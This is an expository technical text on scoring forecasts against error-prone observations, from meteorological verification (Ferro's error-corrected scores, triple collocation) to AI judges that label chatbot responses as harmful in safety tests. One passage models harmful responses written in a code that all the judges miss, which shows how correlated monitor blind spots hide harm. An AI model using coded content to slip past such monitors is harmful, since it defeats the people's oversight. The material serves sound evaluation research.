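If the observation errors average zero and have nothing to do with the forecast errors, the last term vanishes. The true root-mean-square error is then

√(measured error² − observation error²)

For example, if wind speed forecasts differ from the readings by 2.0 m/s and the instrument's error is 1.0 m/s, the true forecast error is √(4 − 1), or about 1.73 m/s (own calculation).

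In *Accounting for the effect of observation errors on verification*, Bowler (2007) applied this correction to forecasts from the UK Met Office's global ensemble for November 2006 to January 2007. The observations were weather-balloon measurements of wind at a pressure of 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up. Bowler assumed that the observation errors had a known distribution, with a standard deviation of 1.6 m/s, and didn't depend on the observed value, the forecast or each other.

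The correction can be badly wrong if forecast and observation errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 in the example above, the true forecast error is 2.30 m/s, so the measured 2.0 m/s was already too low and the subtraction made it even lower (own calculation). The formula also fails if the assumed observation error is larger than the measured difference, because it then requires the square root of a negative number.

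When two forecasts are scored against the same observations, subtracting the observation error variance lowers both squared errors by the same amount. This can't change which forecast ranks higher, but it does change the percentage improvement of one over the other. A drop in error from 2.0 to 1.8 m/s is a 10% improvement before the correction. After it, the errors are 1.73 and 1.50 m/s, a 14% improvement (own calculation).

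### Adding noise to the forecasts

Another approach is to make the forecast as noisy as the observation. Bowler added random errors of the right size to the ensemble members before ranking them, and the rank histogram for three-day wind forecasts became nearly flat. The method for comparing rain gauges with grid boxes works the same way.

For a yes/no event no random numbers are necessary. If the forecaster gives the event a probability f, the probability of a report is

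g = (1 − q0) + J·f

The evaluator converts each forecast into the probability that spotters will report a tornado, then scores that probability against the reports. Suppose spotters miss 10% of tornadoes and report one on 10% of the occasions when there is none. An honest forecast of 100% then becomes 90%, which is the best possible prediction of the reports, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying.

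But the score still depends on the quality of the reports. If the true chance of the event is π and the chance of a report is r = (1 − q0) + J·π, the expected Brier score of g is

r(1 − r) + J²(f − π)²

The second term is smallest when f equals π, so forecasters do best by reporting their honest probability. The first term reflects both the event's unpredictability and the reporting errors, and the factor J² shrinks every difference between forecasters' scores. A forecaster tested in a district with poor spotters can therefore score worse than a less skilled one tested where the spotters are good (own calculation).

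Ferro considers the existing approaches unsatisfactory because they can reward the wrong forecast and their scores can vary with observation quality. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*, a 2024 textbook by Bach, Baptista and colleagues, draws a similar distinction between these problems. Adding noise to the forecasts restores forecasters' incentive to report what they believe, but comparing forecasts fairly across noise levels requires an unbiased score.

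Bowler similarly objects that adding noise treats observation error as a fault in the forecast. The alternative is deconvolution, which estimates the distribution of true values from the distribution of observed ones. In Bowler's wind data, the estimated true values were slightly less spread out than the observed values. The choice between the methods hardly matters for rank histograms, but it does matter for forecasts of whether the wind will exceed 10 m/s, because extra noise makes a forecast less able to distinguish windy days from calm ones.

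### The tornado forecasts of 1884

The quantity J comes from one of the first disputes about forecast scoring, which Ebert and Milne (2022) describe in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*. In 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of tornado predictions.

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed |
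|---|---|---|
| Tornado predicted | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado predicted | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Critics soon pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. That year, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed scoring the forecasts by the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which he predicted one.

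28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Peirce's skill score is 0 for a forecaster who predicts "no tornado" every time, and for any forecast made at random. Ebert and Milne argue that it is the only skill score in the literature adequate for rare and severe events. If we replace Finley's predictions with spotters' reports and the observations with the truth, the same formula gives sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is Youden's J.

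Peirce's score also changes little when observers miss tornadoes. If observers missed half the tornadoes, regardless of what Finley had predicted, the true counts would be 56 correct tornado predictions, 44 false alarms and 46 misses. Finley's score would rise only from 0.52 to 0.53, while the share of his tornado warnings that were right would double from 28% to 56% (own calculation).

### Error-corrected scores

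Ferro's solution is the error-corrected score, written s*, which uses only the forecast f and the report Y. As Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, write the condition, it must satisfy

E[s*(f, Y) | X = x] = s(f, x)

In words, whatever the truth x is, the corrected score must equal, on average over the possible reports, the ordinary score against the truth. For a yes/no event this gives two equations, one for when the event happens and one for when it doesn't:

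q1·s*(f, 1) + (1 − q1)·s*(f, 0) = s(f, 1)

(1 − q0)·s*(f, 1) + q0·s*(f, 0) = s(f, 0)

To find s*(f, 1), multiply the upper equation by q0 and the lower one by 1 − q1, then subtract. The terms with s*(f, 0) disappear, and s*(f, 1) is left with the factor q0q1 − (1 − q0)(1 − q1), which simplifies to J. The other score follows in the same way:

s*(f, 1) = [q0·s(f, 1) − (1 − q1)·s(f, 0)] / J

s*(f, 0) = [q1·s(f, 0) − (1 − q0)·s(f, 1)] / J

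To check that the result is unbiased, suppose the event happens. Spotters report it with probability q1, so the average corrected score is q1·s*(f, 1) + (1 − q1)·s*(f, 0). When we insert the two formulas, the s(f, 0) terms cancel and the s(f, 1) terms add up to s(f, 1) × J/J = s(f, 1), the ordinary score against the truth. The same steps give s(f, 0) when the event doesn't happen (own derivation).

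Take a forecast of 90% with q1 = q0 = 0.9, so that J = 0.8. The ordinary Brier score is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The corrected scores are

s*(0.9, 1) = (0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.81) / 0.8 = −0.09

s*(0.9, 0) = (0.9 × 0.81 − 0.1 × 0.01) / 0.8 = 0.91

A Brier score corrected for observation errors can fall below zero, which is better than perfect. The negative score compensates for the times when the event happens but nobody reports it, and the forecaster gets an undeserved 0.91. If the event happens and has a 90% chance of being reported, the average is 0.9 × (−0.09) + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.01, the score that perfect observations would give (own calculation). Corrected scores are therefore useful only when averaged.

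| Stated probability | Score against the truth | Ordinary score against reports | Noise added to forecast | Error-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | **0.000** | 0.100 | **0.090** | **0.000** |
| 90% | 0.010 | **0.090** | 0.096 | 0.010 |
| 80% | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.116 | 0.040 |

*Own calculation of expected Brier scores for an event that is certain to happen, with q1 = q0 = 0.9. The best score in each column is in bold.*

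The correction makes the score noisier. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the correction multiplies the difference between the two possible scores by 1/J. For a given forecast, an evaluator needs 1/J² times as many observations to estimate the corrected average as precisely as the uncorrected one, which is 1.6 times as many at J = 0.8 and four times as many at J = 0.5. At J = 0 the formulas would divide by zero (own calculation).

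The correction also requires accurate error rates. If spotters miss 10% of tornadoes but the evaluator assumes they miss 20%, the honest forecaster in the table gets an average score of −0.14 (own calculation), even though a true Brier score can't be negative. The evaluator doesn't need to know how common tornadoes are, and can use different error rates for different districts. But the reports must depend only on whether a tornado occurred. If spotters watch the sky more closely after a tornado warning, their error rates depend on the forecast, and a correction with a single pair of rates will be biased.

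Ferro gives a general method for events with any number of categories and tests the approach on data that include forecasts of tornadoes and aircraft icing. For quantities such as temperature, Ferro corrects the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the mean and variance of the forecast. A closely related case is the logarithmic score for a bell-shaped forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the observation y has an error variance of ω², the corrected score is

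log σ + [(y − μ)² − ω²] / 2σ² + ½ log 2π

This is the ordinary logarithmic score with the error variance subtracted from the squared difference, which is the same subtraction that Bowler used.

### Scoring against the likely truth

Bessac and Naveau start from the observation instead. They ask what the truth probably was, given the reading, and average the ordinary score over the possibilities:

s∨(f, y) = E[s(f, X) | Y = y]

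Suppose temperatures on similar days average 10 degrees with a variance of 4, and an instrument with an error variance of 1 reads 15 degrees. The best estimate of the true temperature is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 15 = 14 degrees (own calculation), because an unusually high reading is probably too high. The score uses this estimate and allows for the remaining uncertainty. Bessac and Naveau also give a version for rainfall, where errors tend to be larger when more rain falls.

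Ferro's score requires only the distribution of readings for a given true value. Bessac and Naveau's score also requires the distribution of the true values, such as how often tornadoes occur, but Naveau and Bessac prove that its variance is never larger than that of Ferro's score.

| Score | If the event is reported | If it is not reported | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.154 | 0.31 |
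| Ferro | −0.090 | 0.910 | 0.090 | 0.38 |
| Bessac and Naveau | 0.020 | 0.410 | 0.090 | 0.15 |

*Own calculation of Brier scores for a forecast of 90% when the true chance of the event is 90% and q1 = q0 = 0.9. The average score against the truth would be 0.090.*

Both corrections give the right average here, but the lower variance of Bessac and Naveau's score depends on knowing that the chance of the event was 90%. Their proof that the averages match applies to a fixed forecast distribution, whereas real forecasts change from day to day, and good forecasters know more about a particular day than the long-run average shows. If the evaluator assumed a 50% chance for every day, a forecaster who knew that the event was certain would get the best score by stating 82%, which is further from the truth than the 90% that would get the best uncorrected score (own calculation). To avoid this, the evaluator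 would need the right probability for each day, which is what the forecasters are trying to estimate.

Bessac and Naveau tested their score in a simulation with fixed forecasts. They drew the truth from a normal distribution with a variance of 4 and added observation noise with a variance of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They checked whether the average logarithmic score over 1,000 observations could distinguish imperfect forecasts from the perfect one, and repeated this 10,000 times for each forecast. Their score did about as well as scoring against the truth. The ordinary score rejected the perfect forecast too often, and more so as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, observation error alone adds 0.125 to the perfect forecast's expected score, more than five times the standard error of the average score against the truth (own calculation).

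They also scored a weather model's wind forecasts for a station in Wisconsin, using 744 hourly values from January 2012. They assumed an observation error with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Score | Ideal | Ordinary | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 1.76 | 1.97 (1.52) | 1.81 (1.15) |
| Continuous ranked probability score | 0.73 | 0.82 (0.67) | 0.73 (0.48) |

*Average scores from Bessac and Naveau, with standard deviations in brackets. Lower scores are better.*

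The correction removed about three quarters of the excess in the logarithmic score and all of it in the continuous score. This evidence is weaker than it appears because nobody knows the true wind. The model for the truth comes from a distribution fitted to earlier observations and forecasts, and the correction relies on the same distribution. If that distribution is wrong, the ideal and corrected scores could agree and both be wrong. Bessac and Naveau also warn that the scores are so skewed that a few very poor ones can dominate the average.

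### Pilots' reports of ice

Forecasters check their predictions of ice on aircraft wings against pilots' reports, which contain errors. Briggs, Pocernich and Ruppert tried to account for these errors in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*. They published a version of the method as *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* (2005).

Their skill score measures how much a forecast reduces errors compared with always predicting "no icing". This baseline is easy to beat because 60% of the 15,254 reports mentioned icing. They calculate a skill of 0.342 for the forecast, using reports from the winter of 2003. When they assume that 10% of the "no icing" reports are wrong, the skill drops by a third, to 0.227. With these counts, that would mean pilots miss only about 6% of icing cases (own calculation).

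The size of the drop is doubtful, because the counts and formula in the same presentation give a skill of 0.352 without the correction and 0.359 with it (own calculation). Whether the skill drops at all depends on where the unreported icing was. If it was spread evenly over all the "no icing" reports, the skill falls slightly, from 0.352 to 0.346. But if pilots miss the same share of icing whether or not it was forecast, more of the unreported icing will be where icing was forecast, and the skill rises to 0.384 (own calculation). Evaluators who correct a score using the share of wrong reports, rather than sensitivity and specificity, have to consider whether that share differs between "icing" and "no icing" forecasts.

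Briggs and colleagues also compared 74 pilot reports with measurements from specially equipped research aircraft. Icing was present in 81.1% of the cases where pilots reported it and in 81.0% of those where they didn't. That gives a sensitivity of 72%, a specificity of 29% and a J of 0.002 (own calculation), so in this sample the reports carried almost no information about icing. The sample is small, and Briggs and colleagues say it isn't representative. If the result held generally, no formula could make the evaluation useful, because Ferro's score would multiply the noise by about 400.

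### Checking a model against its own analysis

The methods so far assume that observation errors are unrelated to the forecast. That assumption often fails when meteorologists use an analysis as the reference. To produce an analysis, a weather center starts with a short-range forecast from its own model and adjusts it toward the latest observations. If the model is too warm over an ocean with few instruments, the analysis will probably be too warm there as well, and later forecasts from the same model will appear more accurate than they are.

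Bowler found that the Met Office's forecasts had smaller errors when measured against the analysis than against balloon observations, even after subtracting the observation error. Either the estimate of observation error was too low, or the analysis and the forecasts shared errors. Assuming shared errors, Bowler estimated that the analysis had an error of 0.6 m/s, and that this error's correlation with the forecast error was 0.83 after 12 hours, 0.69 after one day and 0.33 after three days.

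With forecast error F, analysis error A and correlation ρ, the measured error is

√(F² + A² − 2ρFA)

Suppose two 12-hour forecasts both have a true error of 1.5 m/s, but only one comes from the model used to produce the analysis. With Bowler's estimates, that forecast has a measured error of 1.06 m/s and the other 1.62 m/s. For three-day forecasts with a true error of 3.0 m/s, the measured errors are 2.86 and 3.06 m/s (own calculation). The advantage is therefore greatest at short range, where forecast errors are small and the part shared with the analysis is large. Subtracting the analysis error would make this worse, because it would reduce the favored 12-hour forecast's measured error from 1.06 to 0.87 m/s.

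AI weather models can gain a similar advantage by learning from an analysis, because training rewards them for reproducing its errors. Bröcker and colleagues point out that current AI models all take their "observations" from analyses by conventional models. They want benchmarks to include real observations, and they want evaluators to examine how far AI forecasts inherit the statistical properties of their training data. They also call for standard tests that are fair to models with different grids and training data, and for proper significance testing, since most evaluations cover only one or a few years. They warn against letting the needs of AI systems determine how people evaluate them.

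Choosing a reference arbitrarily is risky for conventional forecasts too. Ramon and colleagues measured the error that results when evaluators of seasonal forecasts choose arbitrarily between a reanalysis and point observations.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* shows how evaluators can respond when references disagree. It compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. The main reference is HRES-fc0, the European Centre's own analysis. The paper, which Ferro coauthored, also uses error-corrected scores and checks the results against weather stations.

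At three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the continuous ranked probability score by 25% and WeatherGen by 17%. For record-breaking heat, they improved the Brier score by 24% and 21%, respectively. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. Errors in the reference can make any ensemble look too narrow, but all the ensembles were scored against the same reference, and the station observations supported the AI models' lead.

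The paper also suggests why HRES, the European Centre's single high-resolution forecast, beat AI models on record-breaking weather in earlier studies. Those models were trained to minimize squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. HRES forecasts one possible outcome, which is sometimes extreme. If so, part of HRES's lead came from comparing two different kinds of forecast, and correcting for observation error would not remove that part.

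### How much meteorologists use these corrections

Most routine verification still treats observations as exact. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines accuracy as agreement between the forecast and "the truth (as represented by observations)". Bessac and Naveau wrote in 2021 that few studies had dealt with errors in the verification data. There are some signs of wider interest. For example, the reference list in the documentation for METplus, a verification software package, includes a 2008 paper on how observation error affects the evaluation of ensembles. But the recent application to AI weather models involved the method's inventor, so it isn't evidence that other meteorologists have adopted the method.

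The working group argues that ignoring observation error does little harm when forecast errors are much larger. If the forecast error is 5 m/s and the observation error is 1 m/s, ignoring the observation error overstates the forecast error by only 2%. If both are 1 m/s, it overstates it by 41% (own calculation). The corrections therefore matter most for short-range forecasts and the best models, but those are also the cases where the result depends most on the assumed size of the observation error. Bowler notes in a presentation that this error is difficult to estimate.

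## Estimating label error when the truth is unavailable

Corrections like Ferro's require knowing the labels' error rates. An evaluator can pay for a few better labels and use them to count the mistakes in the cheap ones. Alternatively, the evaluator can compare several imperfect sources and estimate each one's error rate from their disagreements, but this works only if the sources' errors are unrelated.

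### Counting mistakes against a gold set

A gold set is a small set of items that people have labeled with extra care. Suppose experts label 200 responses from a safety test and find 20 of them harmful. An AI judge flags 18 of those 20 and passes 171 of the other 180.

| | Judge correct | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (q1) | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Specificity (q0) | 171 of 180 | 95% | 91% to 97% |

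*Own calculation, using Wilson intervals.*

The sensitivity interval is about four times as wide because it rests on only 20 responses. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) treat every possible rate as equally likely before updating on the counts. This gives almost the same sensitivity interval here. They search within narrower, 75% intervals for the combination of harm rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fits both the gold labels and the judge's labels. In their tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't divide the data into groups.

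For rare harms, uncertainty about specificity affects the estimated rate more than uncertainty about sensitivity does, even though specificity has the narrower interval. Suppose the judge flags 13.5% of the responses in a very large test. Solving p = (1 − q0) + J·t for t gives a true rate of 10%. Varying sensitivity across its interval gives rates from 9.2% to 13.1%, while doing the same with specificity gives 5.3% to 12.4% (own calculation).

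Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all the sources of uncertainty. With n test responses, and m1 harmful and m0 harmless items in the gold set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Their interval, which also adjusts the counts slightly, runs from 6.0% to 14.2% in this example. Having the judge label more responses can't narrow it, because all the remaining uncertainty comes from the gold set. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling about ten harmful and ten harmless items, then using the results to choose the best mix. When harms are rare, the best mix is mostly harmless items. A gold set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless items would measure sensitivity better but raise the standard error of the corrected rate from 1.9 to 2.3 points (own calculation).

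The formula works even if the gold set and the test contain different shares of harmful responses. But it is only valid if the judge's error rates are the same in both, and they evidently weren't in the MLCommons benchmark.

### When the gold labels are wrong too

Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth and assume that people have already settled any disagreements. Walter and Irwig write that medical researchers may likewise assume that a senior clinician's diagnosis is always right. Any mistakes the clinician makes then bias the error rates estimated for everyone else.

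Suppose 10% of responses are truly harmful, and the experts catch 90% of these and correctly pass 98% of the rest. The judge has a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 95%, and its mistakes are independent of the experts'. Measured against the experts' labels, its specificity is 94%, but its sensitivity appears to be only 76%. Harmless responses are so common that a sixth of the experts' "harmful" labels are false alarms. The judge correctly passes nearly all of those, and each pass is counted as a miss.

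Correcting the judge's 13.5% with these measured rates gives 10.8%, exactly the share of responses the experts would have labeled harmful (own calculation). The correction can only recover what the experts would have said. A judge that copied all the experts' mistakes would appear perfect.

### Three instruments and no truth

Meteorologists can estimate errors without a gold set if they have three measurements of the same quantity. Two aren't enough, because they give only three statistics for estimating four unknowns. The statistics are the variance of each measurement and their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. The unknowns are the variance of the truth, the two error variances and any difference in scale.

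Stoffelen (1998), in *Scatterometry*, a doctoral thesis that includes the original paper on the method, showed that a third system solves the problem. The method is called triple collocation, because it needs three readings from the same place and time. Let x, y and z be the readings and t the true value:

x = t + εx

y = ay·t + by + εy

z = az·t + bz + εz

The ε terms are random errors, and x sets the scale. Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2012), in *Triple collocation*, list the assumptions. The errors must be unrelated to each other and to the truth, their typical size must be constant, the reference must be unbiased, and a straight line must be enough to convert one system's scale to another's. If T is the variance of the truth, the covariances are then

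Cov(x, y) = ay·T

Cov(x, z) = az·T

Cov(y, z) = ay·az·T

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves T. The variance of x is T plus its error variance, so

error variance of x = Var(x) − Cov(x, y)·Cov(x, z) / Cov(y, z)

The formulas for y and z are the same with the letters exchanged. Suppose that wind readings from a buoy, a satellite and a weather model have these variances (on the diagonal) and covariances:

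| | Buoy | Satellite | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buoy | 29.00 | 22.50 | 27.50 |
| Satellite | 22.50 | 23.25 | 24.75 |
| Model | 27.50 | 24.75 | 31.25 |

*Invented example, in m²/s².*

The variance of the truth is 22.5 × 27.5 / 24.75 = 25, so the buoy's error variance is 29 − 25 = 4. The same steps give 3 for the satellite and 1 for the model, each on its own scale. Relative to the buoy, the satellite reads 10% low and the model 10% high (own calculation).

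Stoffelen applied the method to winds from March 1995, using ocean buoys, a US forecast model and a scatterometer, a satellite radar that infers wind from the roughness of the sea. The 40,091 triplets came from only 1,465 independent buoy readings. For one component of the wind, the estimated error was largest for the buoys, which researchers often treated as "surface truth". It was 2.02 m/s for the buoys, 1.89 for the satellite and 1.11 for the model.

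The "truth" here was the average wind over the large areas that the model can resolve, whereas a buoy records the wind at one point, so the result doesn't mean the buoys were poor instruments. For the local wind, Stoffelen put their error at 1.41 m/s. The buoys and the satellite also detect small-scale variations that the model misses, and these count as a shared error. Stoffelen couldn't determine the size of this shared error from the three datasets and had to use an estimate from earlier work.

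If all three systems have the same scale, an equivalent formula uses only the variances of their differences. The error variance of A is half of Var(A − B) + Var(A − C) − Var(B − C). Engineers use this formula to compare clocks, as in *SimpleClock* (2026). It also shows how shared errors distort the estimates. Suppose A, B and C have error variances of 4, 3 and 1, but A and B share an error with a variance of 2. The estimates are then 2, 1 and 3, so C appears to have the largest error variance when it has the smallest (own calculation). An error common to all three cancels out of every difference, so *SimpleClock* notes that detecting it requires a separate comparison with a traceable reference.

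*Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (Vandal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses triple collocation to compare a new way of measuring wind from satellite images with the US weather agency's existing method. Weather balloons were the third system. The new method had a smaller estimated error in three water-vapor bands (3.31 against 3.76 m/s in one of them) but a larger one in an infrared band (4.17 against 3.04 m/s).

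The balloons' estimated errors were 3.7 to 4.9 m/s, far larger than their instrument error. Both satellite methods track the same clouds and moisture over a wide area, so they share an error relative to a balloon, which measures a single point. The formula attributes this shared error to the balloon, which lowers both satellite methods' estimated errors equally and doesn't change their ranking. Vandal and colleagues excluded the ERA5 reanalysis because it uses data from both the balloons and the existing satellite method. However, they had trained the new method on balloon readings from the months before and after the test period. If it learned any systematic balloon errors, the comparison would favor it.

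Weather centers may also be able to estimate observation error from their routine work, using a method by Desroziers and colleagues (2005) that Bowler mentions. Let f be a center's short-range forecast, o the observation and a the analysis that combines them. If the forecast and observation errors are unrelated and the center weights the two correctly, the average of (o − a)(o − f) equals the observation error variance. Suppose the error variance is 3 for the forecast and 1 for the observation. The average of (o − f)² is then 4, and the analysis should move three quarters of the way from the forecast to the observation. The difference o − a is then a quarter of o − f, so the product averages 1, which matches the observation error variance. If the center wrongly moves the analysis only halfway, the product averages 2 (own calculation). The method therefore depends on the center's existing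 assumptions about the errors. Centers can improve those assumptions by repeating the calculation, but only if the forecast and observation errors have different patterns, such as forecast errors that extend over wider areas.

### Three labelers and a yes-or-no truth

For yes/no labels, statisticians use latent-class models, which treat the truth as a hidden category. Triple collocation doesn't directly apply to these labels because their errors depend on the truth. The only possible error on a harmful response is missing it, and the only possible error on a harmless one is flagging it.

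Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a model for estimating errors in patient records when the true answers are unknown. The algorithm starts with a guess at each item's true label, such as the majority vote. It estimates each labeler's error rates from these guesses, then revises the guesses by giving more weight to labelers who seem more accurate. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

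The model assumes conditional independence, meaning that among truly harmful responses, one labeler's verdict gives no information about another's, and the same holds among harmless ones. Three labelers are then enough to estimate the unknowns. Their yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns: the true rate t, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two labelers would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

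Having as many numbers as unknowns doesn't guarantee a solution, but here there is one. The covariance between the labels of A and B is

Cov(A, B) = JA·JB·t(1 − t)

where JA and JB are the labelers' values of J. As in triple collocation, multiplying two covariances and dividing by the third isolates one labeler, which gives JA²·t(1 − t). To separate JA from t, take each label's deviation from that labeler's average, multiply the three deviations together and average over all items. The result is JA·JB·JC·t(1 − t)(1 − 2t), which supplies the missing equation for t. Each labeler's overall share of "harmful" labels then gives the separate values of q1 and q0 (own derivation).

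The method fails if any labeler's J is 0. It fits the data equally well with "harmful" and "harmless" swapped, so the evaluator has to assume that the labelers do better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the Dawid–Skene model to AI judges, chooses the labeling that agrees with the majority vote.

Two labelers can be enough to estimate label error if they both label two groups with different true rates. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed this for medical tests. Each group supplies three numbers, so two groups supply enough to solve for the six unknowns, which are the true rate in each group and the sensitivity and specificity of each labeler. An evaluator could use responses from a safer and a less safe chatbot as the two groups, but each labeler would have to be equally accurate on both, and labelers' accuracy often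 varies with the system that wrote the response.

### Three judges with the same blind spot

Suppose a test has 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. Sixty of these are in plain language, and the other 40 use a code that none of three AI judges can decode. Each judge independently flags 95% of the plain harmful responses and 2% of all other responses, including the coded ones.

| | Truth | Latent-class estimate |
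|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are harmful | 10% | 6% |
| Each judge's sensitivity | 57.8% | 95% |
| Each judge's specificity | 98% | 98% |

*Own calculation, ignoring sampling error.*

The judges look excellent but miss over 40% of the harmful responses. Neither a larger test nor a check of the model's fit would reveal this, because the labels exactly match the pattern that three independent judges with 95% sensitivity would produce if only 60 responses were harmful. The model doesn't include a definition of "harmful", so it estimates whatever hidden category best explains why the judges agree, which here is "harmful in a way the judges can recognize".

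If only some of the judges share errors, treating them all as independent can give worse labels than ignoring the extra judges. Suppose two judges always give the same verdict and are right 80% of the time, while a third, independent judge is right 90% of the time. The first two label a response harmful and the third labels it harmless. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the response is harmful is 31%. A model that treats the judges as independent counts the same evidence twice and puts the chance at 64% (own calculation). *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which assuming independence leads to the wrong label even when the model is given each judge's true error rates.

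### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

Real AI judges are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another. The truth was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.391. The standard formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

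k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli's panel of nine judges was equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. With the same correlation of 0.391 between judges, adding more could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. The Dawid–Skene model didn't solve the problem, as it was right on 70.7% of the items and a simple majority vote was right on 72.0%. On three other datasets, the model ranged from 0.1 points worse than majority vote to 0.8 points better.

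Some of these shared errors may be reasonable opinions, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes. People share errors too, though fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth four to six independent ones.

Choosing judges from different companies makes their errors only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's main test, the average error correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different ones. Asking one model several times is also no substitute for using more judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated answers in every model and prompt it examined.

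More accurate judges seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this across many models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reported an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models, on pairs from RewardBench 2. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs they judged, but their error correlation was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

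These figures are calculated as if the benchmark's labels were exact, which can exaggerate the correlation. When a label is wrong, all the judges who answer correctly appear to make the same mistake. Suppose three judges are each actually wrong on 3.3% of pairs, independently of one another, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Each judge would appear to be 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.56 (own calculation). Wrong labels could account for the entire result, and Land and Bikel's audit suggests that RewardBench 2 has many wrong labels.

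Hossain and colleagues tested for label noise by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the error correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they report this for the ten weaker judges, which are wrong on over a third of the pairs, so a few more wrong labels make little difference. The effect is much larger for accurate judges, because wrong labels make up a larger share of their apparent errors. This may partly explain why error correlation seems to rise with accuracy.

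Wrong labels are a less convincing explanation for the results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences. The same three frontier judges agreed with only 71% of its labels and had an error correlation of 0.60. If the judges' errors were independent, about 24% of the labels would have to be wrong to produce these results (own calculation), but Pan and colleagues' error-detection tool flagged only 1.4%. The judges more likely share a view of safety that differs from the labels, and that view may or may not be mistaken. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that two kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. Its data were consistent with several possible causes, including overly literal reading, shared training and disagreement among the human raters.

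### What outside evidence adds

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that without assumptions about how judges' errors depend on each other, their labels alone are compatible with every true rate from 0% to 100%. The judges might give the same patterns of verdicts to harmful and harmless responses, and then their labels would contain no information about harm. Adding judges or prompts doesn't rule this out.

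Outside evidence about accuracy does narrow the range. If a judge flags a share p of responses, and its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ t ≤ p/a

For the judge that flagged 13.5% of responses, the gold set gave lower limits of about 70% for sensitivity and 91% for specificity. If both limits hold, the true rate is between 5% and 19% (own calculation). This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on how the judge's errors relate to those of other raters.

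The outside labels need to include responses on which the judges agree, because the judges can all make the same mistake. In the example with coded language, the three judges disagree on only about two of the 40 coded responses, so experts who reviewed only disagreements would miss nearly all the coded responses. The judges unanimously pass about 885 responses, including 38 harmful ones. Experts who understood the code and read a random 100 of the unanimously passed responses would find about four harmful ones on average, and at least one 99% of the time (own calculation).

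## Applying corrected scores to benchmarks, safety tests and reward models

An evaluator who has estimated a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct a measured rate with one line of arithmetic. If the judge flags a share p of the responses, the estimated true share of harmful ones is

t = (p + q0 − 1) / J

This is the equation for unequal error rates, solved for t. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is using the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues, among others, now propose it for AI judges.

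### One formula from two fields

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is a special case of Ferro's error-corrected score. Imagine a forecaster who always gives a 0% chance that a response is harmful. The Brier score is then 1 for each harmful response and 0 for each harmless one, so its average is the share of harmful responses. Ferro's formulas turn these two scores into

s*(0, 1) = q0 / J

s*(0, 0) = −(1 − q0) / J

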